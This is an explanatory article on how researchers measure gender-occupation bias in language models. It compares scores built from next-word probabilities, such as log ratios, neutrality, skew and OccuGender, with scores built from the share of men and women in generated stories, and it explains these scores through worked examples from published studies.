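# Gender and occupation bias in language models measured from word probabilities and from generated text

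## The two ways of measuring, and the words used for them

Gender-occupation bias in a language model is a tendency to connect particular jobs with men or with women. A language model is a program that learns from very large collections of human writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers measure this bias in two main ways. They look at the probabilities the model gives to words such as "he" and "she" after the name of an occupation, or they have the model write something and check whether the person in it is a man or a woman.

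For the first kind of test, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, gave models the fragment "Nurse is" without having them generate any text. They added up the probabilities of eleven male words ("he", "his", "boy" and so on) coming next, did the same for eleven female words, and compared the totals. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used a similar fragment, "The nurse was a". In that test, nurse leaned female, but 83% of the 388 occupations leaned male.

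For the second kind of measurement, Lum and colleagues asked models for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a nurse. They collected at least 30 stories per model and occupation, and counted a story as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns referred to males. The result is a share, such as 27 out of 30 stories about a woman. Across the models they compared, they found no significant correlation between the numbers from the two kinds of measurement.

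### From probabilities to text

A model works with tokens, which are pieces of text, often a whole short word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. After a fragment about a nurse, "she" and "he" usually get only part of the total probability, so researchers rescale their two probabilities to sum to 1. If "she" gets 0.30 and "he" gets 0.10, the rescaled probability of "she" is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

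To write text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. This is called sampling, and the person running the model can adjust it. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely: at 0.7, the 75% in the example becomes about 83%. If the software always takes the most likely token, it picks "she" every time. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely ones, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) varied temperature, top-k and top-p while counting men and women in generated text. The changes made little difference to a model that had only had its first training, but shifted the results for versions with further training.

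That first training, on ordinary text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests and answers. Preference training then makes it more likely to give answers that raters (people or other models) prefer. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some test.

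A prompt that suits a base model may not suit a fine-tuned one. Thaler and colleagues compared three versions of OLMo, a model with public training data: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after preference training as well. They gave the base model unfinished sentences ("On a typical day, the nurse ...") and the other two versions questions, because the base model did not answer questions coherently. Their comparison of the base model with the other two therefore changes the prompt as well as the model.

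The two methods also differ in the access they require. Lum and colleagues ran their story test on GPT-4 and Mistral's Mixtral, but could not get next-word probabilities from either model's provider. When a company offers a model only as a service and withholds the probabilities, outsiders can measure only the generated text.

### Why gender and occupation

Part of the answer is convenience. A test of this kind needs a list of jobs, a few gendered words, and a template, which is a fixed sentence with a slot for a job or a gendered word. Lists of jobs already exist. WinoBias, a 2018 collection of test sentences, included occupations sorted into male-majority and female-majority groups using US labour statistics, and Lum and colleagues took 20 from each group. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) still uses the same lists, with nurse, cashier and librarian in the female group and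 carpenter, lawyer and mechanic in the male group.

Labour statistics also give researchers something to compare a model with. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women in each detailed occupation every year. For 2025 it reported 20.3% for software developers, 42.9% for lawyers and 97.1% for preschool and kindergarten teachers. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) also tested the model GPT-2 on religion, sexuality and political affiliation, but they found no consistent, detailed figures on those traits to compare its output with.

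Habit also shaped how bias is measured. WinoBias and a similar collection, Winogender, were built to test coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) describes how developers then adopted both collections as general tests of "bias" in text, and how the same pairing of gender and occupation carried over into tests of image generators. Short stories have become similarly standard in tests of generated text. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) notes that audits of social bias often use stories even when fiction is not their subject.

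Lum and colleagues, citing Weidinger and colleagues, say that about 17% of bias evaluations deal with gender and occupation, and call this the most common pairing. The percentage is based on only 83 evaluations, which were those of "representation harms" that Weidinger and colleagues knew of by October 2023. That category includes toxic language as well as the misrepresentation of groups. Fourteen of the evaluations dealt with gender and occupation, and only six of those dealt with nothing else.

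### Biased compared with what?

Data USA's *Registered nurses* reports that women made up 87.8% of US registered nurses in 2024. A model whose stories about nurses feature a woman 88% of the time would match the workforce almost exactly. It would be far from parity, an equal number of men and women, with a gap of 76 percentage points between the two shares. If the standard is that a model should not assume a gender when the prompt gives none, nearly every story would fail. A second model that splits its nurses evenly would achieve parity but under-represent women by about 38 points relative to the workforce.

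Published tests use all of these standards. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) treats an occupation as balanced when 12 of its 24 stories are about women and 12 about men. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares invented people in 41 occupations with US workforce shares. It finds women only slightly over-represented among nurses, but their real share is near 88%, so it could not be exceeded by much. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) offers the model a choice of "he", "she" and "they" after "I have a friend who is a firefighter", and treats "they" as a separate category for people who are non-binary or whose gender is unknown.

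The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) scored the same probabilities in two ways, using models that fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Their "normative" score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's split between men and women is between 45 and 55%. Their "descriptive" score is the percentage for which the model agrees with census data on whether the job is mostly female, mostly male or balanced. On US occupations, the smaller version of the model BERT scored higher than the larger one on the normative score (17.3% to 12.5%) but lower on the descriptive score (43.3% to 48.9%).

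A model can also get a respectable descriptive score by leaning female on every job in the list. The larger version of another model, RoBERTa, reached 42.8% on the US list by matching only female-majority occupations, with no matches among the male-majority or balanced ones.

Kirk and colleagues ran into the same problem with GPT-2. In jobs where women hold fewer than a quarter of US posts, the model's share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points above their actual share, and in jobs where women hold more than three quarters, it was 6.5 points below. GPT-2 therefore erred towards equality when compared with the workforce, but it was still plainly stereotyped when compared with an equal split. Kirk and colleagues left open whether a model should reflect existing inequality or correct for it.

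Researchers prompted GPT-2 with "The woman works as a" and found that nurse made up 11% of the jobs it generated, whereas nurses make up about 4% of employed American women. These percentages measure the share of nurses among women, not the share of women among nurses. A model can be close to the workforce on one measure and far from it on the other.

Touileb and colleagues argue for the workforce standard on the grounds that a realistic picture of society already contains disparities and that a census offers reliable figures for them. But those figures differ from country to country and partly reflect past unfairness. Kirk and colleagues list discrimination among the reasons why women cluster in a few jobs. The argument looks weak for bedtime stories. Lum and colleagues worry that stereotyped stories could narrow children's ideas of which jobs are open to them, and using accurate employment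 figures would not address that concern. The workforce share seems the more sensible target for a set of invented users meant to represent a real profession.

Assuming no gender is perhaps the most natural standard for an assistant that knows nothing about the person, but many scores cannot detect it. Lum and colleagues drop any text without gendered pronouns, and Thaler and colleagues discard texts with no gendered terms or with mixed ones. Under either rule, if a model wrote 28 stories about a nurse with "they" and two with "she", its nurses would be scored as entirely female.

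*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compares stories from ten models with US workforce shares and with human ratings of how male or female each occupation seems. All ten models wrote about women more than either comparison would suggest. But every model's ranking of occupations from most male to most female was closer to the human ratings than to the workforce shares. A model's overall tilt toward one gender and its ordering of occupations are separate, so anyone claiming that two measures agree has to specify whether they agree on the tilt or the ordering.

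### What "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have meant

Researchers usually sort bias measures into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the meaning of these terms has changed more than once. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) used them when much of the research concerned word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words as points in space, with related words near each other. Intrinsic measures described the geometry of that space, for instance whether male words lie closer to words about careers than female words do. Extrinsic measures described how well a finished application worked for different groups. In one of the paper's examples, "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a system that expects farmers to be men may link "she" to the nurse.

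Large language models made the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic measures less clear. Lum and colleagues note that a 2022 comparison by Cao and colleagues counted two tests as intrinsic, although both use word probabilities rather than the embedding space. Lum and colleagues object that such probabilities are already a kind of behaviour, since they determine how often the model would produce each word over many draws. By contrast, *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reserved "intrinsic" for internal representations and called the difference in probability between "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer" extrinsic.

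By 2023 some researchers had changed the distinction again, using "intrinsic" for tests run before fine-tuning and "extrinsic" for tests run after it. Lum and colleagues describe a study by Ladhak and colleagues in which the intrinsic test had a base model complete "[name] is a citizen of". The extrinsic test counted how often the model, once fine-tuned to write summaries, gave a person the wrong nationality. Both tests measure a model's output, so neither fits the 2020 definition of "intrinsic" as a measure of embedding geometry.

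So "intrinsic measures do not predict extrinsic ones" can be about vectors and applications, about probabilities and applications, or about one model at two stages of its training. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. Naming each measure after what it is computed from is safer, and gives four kinds of measure.

| Measure | Computed from | Example with a nurse | Usual label |
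|---|---|---|---|
| Representation measure | The model's internal vectors | Whether "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he" | Intrinsic |
| Probability measure | The probabilities of particular words, with no text sampled | The probability of "she" after "Nurse is" | Intrinsic for Cao and colleagues, extrinsic for Orgad and Belinkov |
| Generation measure | Text the model has written | The share of stories about a nurse in which the nurse is a woman | Extrinsic, as in Thaler and colleagues |
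| Task measure | Performance or decisions on a task | Errors in linking "she" to the farmer whom the nurse treated | Extrinsic |

All four need a demographic proxy, which is a word that stands in for a group, such as "she", "man" or a first name. Two studies that report bias on the same data set may have used different kinds of measure. Orgad and Belinkov point out that the sentences in WinoBias can be used to count coreference errors, to compare the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, or to test internal vectors.

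## Bias scores computed from word probabilities

Bias measures based on word probabilities differ in the words and sentences they use and in how they turn the probabilities of male and female words into a score.

### The log-ratio score

OpenAI used a log-ratio score when it tested GPT-3 in 2020. For each occupation, its researchers compared the probability of female words ("woman", "female" and so on) after "The [occupation] was a" with that of male words. They took the logarithm of the ratio and averaged the results over all $N$ occupations:

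$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\log\frac{P(\text{female}\mid o)}{P(\text{male}\mid o)}$$

This is the same as subtracting log P(male) from log P(female) for each occupation and averaging the differences. A score of zero means female and male words are equally likely, and a negative score means male words are more likely. The logarithm gives opposite ratios scores of equal size, so a female-to-male ratio of 1 to 3 gives -1.10 and a ratio of 3 to 1 gives +1.10. Without the logarithm, these ratios (0.33 and 3) would average 1.67, which would look like a bias towards female words.

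GPT-3 scored -1.11. With natural logarithms, $e^{-1.11}$ is about 0.33, so female words were about a third as likely as male ones, as a geometric average across occupations. One occupation at 1 to 9 and another at 1 to 1 would also average 1 to 3. The occupations that leaned most heavily male included legislator, banker and professor emeritus, as well as manual jobs such as mason and millwright. Midwife, receptionist and housekeeper leaned female.

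OpenAI also added an adjective to the prompt, with these results:

| Prompt | Score | Female to male | Female share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The [occupation] was a" | -1.11 | 1 to 3.0 | 25% |
| "The competent [occupation] was a" | -2.14 | 1 to 8.5 | 11% |
| "The incompetent [occupation] was a" | -1.15 | 1 to 3.2 | 24% |

Two adjectives are too few to show whether GPT-3 linked competence with men. Adding "incompetent" hardly moved the score, which rules out one other explanation, that any added adjective makes male words more likely. But if GPT-3 simply linked competence with men, "incompetent" might have moved the score towards women.

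In 2021 Microsoft and NVIDIA ran a similar test on Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It scored -0.77, or about 1 to 2.2, and 78% of 323 occupations leaned male. This bias looks milder than GPT-3's, but the developers warned that the two results were not directly comparable because the tests used different numbers of occupations and different types of template. They concluded only that their model did not seem particularly more or less biased than others trained in similar ways.

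The choice of occupations can change the average considerably. Suppose a model scores -1.5 on every job that leans male and +0.5 on every job that leans female. It averages -1.1 on a list in which 80% of jobs lean male, but only -0.5 on an evenly divided list.

Averaging positive and negative scores can also hide bias. If half the jobs score -2 and the other half +2, the average is zero, although the model strongly favours one gender for every job. DeepMind therefore averaged the absolute values for its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. About a third of the 76 occupations leaned female, with an average of +0.52, and the rest leaned male, with an average of -0.74. From these figures, the ordinary average would be about -0.31, a female-to-male ratio of roughly three to four, and the absolute average would be about 0.66, a ratio of nearly two to one in one direction or the other. Carpenter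 and sheriff were among the most male occupations, and dietitian and receptionist were among the most female. Doctor and hairdresser were both within 0.1 of zero.

### Gender given the job, and the job given gender

All these tests start with a job and look at the probability of a gendered word. Researchers can also start with a gendered word and look at the probability of a job. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, did both. They compared "man" with "woman" after "The doctor is a", and they compared the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and "She is a". Their two scores average absolute log ratios over a set $O$ of occupations and $G$ pairs of matching words, such as "he" and "she":

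$$CB|o = \frac{1}{|O|\,G}\sum_{o}\sum_{i}\left|\log\frac{p(f_i\mid o)}{p(m_i\mid o)}\right| \qquad CB|g = \frac{1}{|O|\,G}\sum_{o}\sum_{i}\left|\log\frac{p(o\mid f_i)}{p(o\mid m_i)}\right|$$

Here $f_i$ and $m_i$ are the female and male words of pair $i$. The left score starts from the occupation, and the right score starts from the gendered word.

The two directions can give different answers when a model favours "he" everywhere. Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of A given B with that of B given A, shows why:

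$$\log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid o)}{P(\text{he}\mid o)} = \log\frac{P(o\mid \text{she})}{P(o\mid \text{he})} + \log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}$$

The last term measures the general preference for "she" or "he" and is the same for every occupation. In the following invented example, "he" is three times as likely as "she" overall.

| Occupation | Probability after "she" divided by probability after "he" | "She" to "he", given the occupation | Share of "she" |
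|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Teacher | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Carpenter | 1/4 | 1 to 12 | 8% |

"Teacher" is twice as likely after "she" as after "he", but when the occupation given is "teacher", "he" is still more likely than "she". Scoring in either direction puts the three jobs in the same order but gives a different overall lean toward male or female words. Qian and colleagues likewise note that a general imbalance between male and female words has more effect on the score that starts from the occupation.

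The equation is exact only if all its probabilities are consistent with each other. A language model computes its probabilities from the text it is given, so those it produces after "He is a" and "The doctor is a" may not be consistent. Bayes' rule therefore explains why the two scores can differ, but researchers cannot use it to calculate one from the other.

Qian and colleagues used the scores to test a way of reducing bias. They trained a small language model on Daily Mail articles and added a penalty for giving unequal probabilities to paired words such as "he" and "she". With a penalty weight of 0.1, the score that starts from the occupation fell from 1.447 to 0.013, and the other fell from 97.8 to 2.3. An average log ratio of 97.8 would mean a ratio more than 40 digits long, so the two scores are evidently on different scales and only the change in each is informative.

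Both scores had fallen almost to zero, but the balance of male and female words in the model's generated text had barely changed. The text contained 1.46 male words for every female word, compared with 1.42 before the penalty. A penalty weight of 1 brought the ratio down to 1.05. One likely reason is that the penalty and the scores used the same list of gendered word pairs, so training directly targeted what the scores measured. The generated text was also general news, in which many things besides a job title affect whether the next person mentioned is a man or a woman.

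### Correcting for a general preference for "he"

A researcher who wants only the link between a job and a gender can remove the general preference. The method, which goes back to work by Kurita and colleagues in 2019, divides the probability of each pronoun by its probability in the same sentence without the occupation. The latter is called the prior. As a log ratio, the corrected score is:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid \text{sentence})}{P(\text{she}\mid \text{sentence without the job})} - \log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid \text{sentence})}{P(\text{he}\mid \text{sentence without the job})}$$

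In the invented example, the ratio of "she" to "he" for a teacher is 2 to 3, and the prior ratio is 1 to 3. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 2 to 1, so the job is twice as probable given "she" as given "he".

De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, applied a correction of this kind to models such as BERT, which can fill in a hidden word. They took a WinoBias sentence, "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", hid the pronoun, and read off the probabilities of "he" and "she". They then hid "the physician" and "the secretary" as well and read off the probabilities again to get the prior. This assumes the model can still make sense of a sentence with three gaps.

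The correction reduced the models' overall tilt towards men but made their answers more stereotyped. This is probably due at least partly to how de Vassimon Manela and colleagues counted answers. They treated the likelier pronoun as the model's answer, so a probability of 0.51 for "he" counted the same as 0.99, although they excluded sentences in which the two probabilities were within 0.1 of each other. A model that answers "he" for every job has a large tilt but does not distinguish between male-majority and female-majority jobs. Once the correction removes the tilt, some answers for female-majority jobs switch to "she", and the model looks more stereotyped. In the invented example, the correction changes the teacher from "he" to "she" but leaves the log-ratio gap between nurse and carpenter the same.

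Whether to correct a score for the model's prior preference between "he" and "she" depends on the purpose. If a model makes "he" three times as likely as "she" for every job, people who read its text will read mostly about men, and a corrected score leaves that out. The uncorrected score is therefore more natural to compare with the number of men and women in generated text. The choice matters less for ranking occupations, at least when the prior is similar across sentences.

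A model's bias score means little if the model can't do the task. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues checked this by replacing the occupations with "Alice" and "Bob", so that each sentence had a correct pronoun. On the easier of WinoBias's two types of sentence, the standard version of BERT scored about 95 out of 100 for both genders. One version of another model, ALBERT, scored 69 for female pronouns and only 19 for male ones. A gender gap in that model's answers about physicians and secretaries could therefore come from difficulty with the task as well as from stereotypes.

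### Comparing pairs of sentences

Other tests compare the probabilities of whole sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the surrounding or preceding text. Researchers usually add the logarithms instead of multiplying. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two collections from 2020, use this approach for many kinds of stereotype, including gender.

Lum and colleagues cite a CrowS-Pairs example that compares "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" with the same sentence about mansions. The test scores the probability of the words the two sentences share, given the words that differ, so the result doesn't depend simply on whether "trailer parks" is a more common phrase than "mansions". In some StereoSet items, a sentence mentions a group, and the test measures how likely a stereotyped sentence is to follow it.

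The usual summary is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the stereotyped version is more probable, with 50% as the neutral value. This ignores the size of the difference, so a pair in which one sentence is barely more probable counts as much as a pair in which it is a hundred times more probable.

Both collections mostly start from the group and measure the probability of the stereotype, so the wording of the stereotype matters. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* points out that "He served in the military", "He was a soldier" and "He fought as a soldier" express much the same idea, but a model may favour different genders depending on which sentence is used. Gender can be expressed in far fewer ways, so starting from the occupation and measuring the probability of the gender reduces this problem.

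The paper also objects that many test sentences appear with only one stereotype. One of its examples begins "She was confident in" and later mentions a "boys club". If the model fills the gap with "herself", it may be because of the word "she" rather than an association between gender and confidence. Putting every occupation into every template makes it easier to separate the effect of the occupation from that of the template.

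### Neutrality, skew and stereotype

Log ratios have no upper limit, so a few extreme occupations can dominate the average. Lum and colleagues instead rescale the male and female probabilities to sum to 1 and subtract one from the other. They use three scores:

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left|p_o^m - p_o^f\right| \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left(p_o^m - p_o^f\right) \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left(p_o^s - p_o^a\right)$$

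For occupation $o$, $p^m$ and $p^f$ are the male and female shares, $p^s$ is the share of the gender that matches the stereotype, and $p^a$ is the share of the other gender. A high neutrality score means that the model is far from parity, despite the score's name. A bias towards men gives a positive skew but a negative log-ratio score.

The table applies the scores to two invented models. Nurse and librarian count as stereotypically female, and carpenter and lawyer as stereotypically male.

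| | Model A: male / female | Model B: male / female |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 25% / 75% | 70% / 30% |
| Librarian | 55% / 45% | 70% / 30% |
| Carpenter | 90% / 10% | 70% / 30% |
| Lawyer | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| Neutrality | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Skew | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Stereotype | 0.40 | 0 |

For Model A, the differences between the male and female shares are -0.50, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.40. They average 0.20, which is the skew. Their absolute values average 0.45, which is the neutrality score. The stereotype score reverses the signs for the two female jobs, which gives 0.50, -0.10, 0.80 and 0.40. These average 0.40.

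Model B has no stereotypes by this definition because it treats every job alike, but its skew towards men is twice Model A's. Its neutrality score is slightly better than Model A's. A developer choosing the less biased model would pick B if they measured neutrality or stereotype, and A if they measured skew.

Log ratios and differences can also rank models differently. Suppose one model splits two jobs 90/10 in favour of men, while another splits one job 99.9/0.1 and the other evenly. Averaged over the two jobs, the first model has the larger difference (0.80 compared with 0.50), but the second has the more extreme log ratio (-3.45 compared with -2.20). The log ratio gives great weight to whether a word is unlikely or extremely unlikely, a distinction that would seldom be visible in a few dozen generated texts.

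Lum and colleagues calculate neutrality and skew from the words that follow "[occupation] is". In their short test for stereotype, they instead give the model a WinoBias sentence about two occupations, such as a physician and a secretary, ask whom the pronoun refers to, and rescale the probabilities of the two occupations. The score is the probability of the correct answer when the sentence fits the stereotype, minus the probability when it does not. If the model gives "physician" 0.9 after a sentence with "he" and 0.6 after the matching sentence with "she", that pair contributes 0.3. This score is based on the probability of a job title, so it is not quite the same quantity as the stereotype score in the table.

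The terms "skew" and "stereotype" predate these formulas. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues introduced them as separate measures because earlier tests had mainly measured whether pronouns matched stereotypes and had missed a general preference for men. They calculated both from F1, an accuracy measure that, for "he", combines the share of "he" answers that are right with the share of "he" cases the model finds. Their skew is the difference in F1 between the two genders, and their stereotype score is the difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. A skew of 0.2 by their definition therefore does not mean the same as a skew of 0.2 in the table.

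### Choices that change the result

Gopher's developers measured bias using different lists of gendered words. Their full lists included "boy", "husband" and "gentleman" for men, and "girl", "wife" and "lady" for women. When they used only "male" and "female", the measured bias was substantially lower. This may be because people tend to write "male" or "female" when a person's gender is unexpected, so these words may follow stereotypes less closely than "man" and "woman".

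Changing one verb also changed the conclusion about model size. Bias fell slightly as the models grew from 44 million to 280 billion parameters when the prompt was "The [occupation] was a", but not when it was "The [occupation] is a". Someone who had tested only the past tense might have reported that larger models were less biased.

The template also determines which gendered words can follow naturally. "The nurse was a" can be followed by "woman" but hardly by "she". Neither word fits well after "accountant is", which Lum and colleagues used, and "responsible" or "a" would be more natural. Their lists of gendered words nevertheless include "he", "his", "masculinities" and "himselves".

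Suppose a model gives male words a probability of 0.9% after "accountant is", female words 0.1%, and everything else 99%. Rescaling the male and female probabilities to sum to 100% gives a 90/10 split in favour of men. A second model that gives male words 45% and female words 5% gets the same split, although it is 50 times as likely to use a gendered word. The first model's score is also fragile, because if a small change in wording moves 0.1 percentage points from male words to female ones, the split becomes 80/20.

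The first model would begin 99 out of 100 continuations with some other word. Any that mention the accountant's gender would do so later, after words the test does not cover. A probability score is therefore better evidence about the next word than about the rest of the text, especially when the gendered words have low probability.

### OccuGender

*Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* introduced OccuGender, a test designed to reduce several of these problems. It uses 20 jobs dominated by women and 20 dominated by men, chosen from 2021 US labour statistics. On average, women hold 89.2% of the posts in the first group and men hold 94.4% in the second. The researchers put each job into 50 templates, making 2,000 prompts, and averaged the results. They used many templates because models in early trials often favoured men in sentences where the person actively did something, such as giving advice.

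Half the templates prompt the model for a gender directly, for example by telling it to picture a plumber and give the plumber's gender in one word. The paper calls these tests of explicit bias. The other half test implicit bias by leading up to a pronoun. For example, the prompt tells the model to talk about the last time it met a plumber, and the template provides the start of the answer, "I recently met a plumber." The next word could naturally be "He", "She" or "They", so the score is less likely to be based on words that have only a tiny part of the probability.

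OccuGender counts male answers, female answers and a third group that it calls "diverse". For each group $g$, it adds up the probabilities of all the expressions on a list. Some expressions consist of several tokens, so it multiplies the probabilities of their tokens first:

$$P_g = \sum_{i}\prod_{k} P\left(c_k^{(i)}\mid x, c_{<k}^{(i)}\right), \qquad \tilde P_g = \frac{P_g}{P_m + P_f + P_d}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c_k^{(i)}$ is token $k$ of expression $i$, and $c_{<k}^{(i)}$ are the tokens before it. If "Non-binary" consisted of three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.9, it would contribute their product, 0.0162. The final division rescales the three totals to sum to 1. The "diverse" list includes "Neutral" and "They" as well as "Nonbinary", so a high "diverse" share may only mean that the model leaves the gender unspecified.

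The researchers tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow requests. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B:

| Version and type of question | Female-dominated jobs: male / female / diverse | Male-dominated jobs: male / female / diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Base, explicit | 13.0% / 86.9% / 0.1% | 98.9% / 1.0% / 0.1% |
| Base, implicit | 32.4% / 64.0% / 3.6% | 94.0% / 2.2% / 3.8% |
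| Instruction-tuned, explicit | 6.1% / 80.7% / 13.2% | 88.5% / 0.1% / 11.4% |
| Instruction-tuned, implicit | 9.2% / 75.0% / 15.8% | 73.0% / 10.7% / 16.2% |

Even with 25 templates of each kind, results differ between explicit questions, which ask about gender directly, and implicit ones, where gender comes up in passing. In the base model, the female share for female-dominated jobs was 87% on explicit questions and 64% on implicit ones. Implicit questions sometimes produced the more stereotyped answer. In the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, the male share for male-dominated jobs was 73.5% on explicit questions and 89.6% on implicit ones.

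An instruction before the question can have an even larger effect. In a smaller experiment with ten templates, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B gave men a 73.3% share for male-dominated jobs on implicit questions. An instruction to assume that all genders were equally represented in every occupation reduced the male share to 6.8% and raised the diverse share to 64.6%. A general request not to think in stereotypes reduced the male share only to 50.7%. The scores depend on the prompt as well as the model, so an assistant with built-in instructions could score quite differently from the same model without them.

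### When the probabilities are not available

Reading probabilities directly avoids the sampling error from counting a limited number of texts, although the choice of prompts still adds uncertainty. The method requires the probability of every word on the lists, including very unlikely ones. All ten models in the OccuGender study have weights that anyone can download, so the researchers could calculate the probability of any continuation.

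Whether a researcher can compute these scores for a commercial model depends on which token probabilities the provider makes available. If a service returns only the few most likely tokens, the list may contain "he" but not "she". The researcher then knows that "she" is less likely than the last token on the list, but cannot calculate the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities. The problem is worst for the most one-sided occupations, where the less likely pronoun is most likely to be missing.

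## Bias scores computed from generated text

Researchers can also apply the neutrality, skew and stereotype formulas to generated text by replacing the probability of male words with the share of male texts. That share depends on how they word the prompt and how they decide each text's gender. It also has a margin of error because it comes from a limited number of texts.

### From a prompt to a share

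The prompt has to produce a text about one person, with enough detail to show the person's gender. Chen and colleagues asked for the opening of a story and the main character's full name. One prompt from Lum and colleagues asked for an English exercise with many third-person singular pronouns. Such requests produce fewer texts that can't be classified by gender, but they also make the model less likely to leave gender unspecified. The resulting share therefore reflects which gender a model uses when the prompt nearly requires one.

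Chen and colleagues opened a new session for every story, so that no story could influence the next. Many studies keep the model's default temperature, since most users never change it.

If 21 of 30 stories about a nurse are about women and 9 are about men, the shares are 70% and 30%, and the male-minus-female gap is -0.40. *GenderBench* (2025), a collection of gender-bias tests, reports two scores for invented characters. Its "masculine rate" measures the balance between men and women, much like skew, and its "stereotype rate" measures how well the characters' genders match human ratings of the occupations.

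### Leaving the gender open or stating it

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) distinguish two settings. In the gender-assumed setting, the prompt mentions a nurse without specifying a gender, so the generated texts show which gender the model assigns. In the gender-given setting, the prompt specifies that the nurse is a man or a woman, so researchers can compare how the model describes male and female nurses.

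Neither setting can replace the other. A model might describe male and female nurses in the same way but never write about a male nurse unless asked to. Descriptions from gender-assumed texts are also hard to compare. If most of the women a model writes about are nurses and most of the men are carpenters, a difference in tone between the descriptions of women and men may come from the jobs rather than from gender.

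Two common measures of how a text describes people are sentiment and regard. Sentiment is how positive or negative the text's language is overall. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard, which is how favourably a text makes a reader think of the person or group it describes. In one of the paper's examples, a description of a pimp whose friend is happy has positive sentiment but negative regard. In another, a description of someone known for his kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard.

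### Deciding whether a text is about a man or a woman

Lum and colleagues went by the majority of a text's gendered pronouns, counting a tie as female, and dropped texts that had none.

*Probing Explicit and Implicit Gender Bias through LLM Conditional Text Generation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classified generated texts by gender using exclusive word matching. A text counted as female if it contained a word such as "she" or "herself" and no male equivalent. Human raters decided the mixed cases, and texts with no gendered words were classed as either neutral or nonsensical.

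Chen and colleagues inferred gender from the main character's name, because stories often have several characters and some are in the first person. Their software estimates how often a name belongs to a man or a woman, and they excluded only names that belong to a woman 49% to 51% of the time. The table shows what each method would do with three invented texts about a nurse.

| Text | Pronoun majority | Exclusive word matching | Name | Careful reader |
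|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria checks on her patient. He says he slept badly." | Male | Mixed, needs a human rater | Female | Female |
| "My name is Maria, and I love my job." | Dropped | Neutral | Female | Female |
| "Alex finished their shift and went home." | Dropped | Neutral | Whichever gender is more common for "Alex" | Not stated |

The name method was 98.77% accurate on 3,000 stories that Chen and colleagues labelled by hand. But it gives almost every named character a gender, including those the story refers to as "they".

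Other researchers still used pronouns but tried to identify whom they referred to. *Neutrality Bites*, a study of stories about talking animals, used coreference software to find the pronouns that referred to the main character. The software had an average F1 score of 0.95 on 200 hand-labelled stories. The researchers then manually reviewed the stories labelled as neutral or as having no pronoun.

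Stories with two main characters are harder to score. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 for 2,610 stories about couples with different jobs, such as a nanny and a miner. They linked a pronoun to a job if the same sentence contained a word typical of that job, and labelled the remaining stories by hand. In 95% of the stories, the couple was a man and a woman. If the nanny is a woman, the miner is therefore nearly always a man, so the genders given to the two jobs are not independent evidence about stereotypes.

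A language model can also classify the texts. Gadhia and colleagues had one label each text "male", "female" or "none", and the label matched the gender stated in the prompt for 90.5% of texts. It chose the wrong gender for 5.5% and "none" for 4%. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, they make the tested model look more balanced than it is. At that error rate, if every text were about a woman, about 94% would be labeled "female" after excluding the "none" labels.

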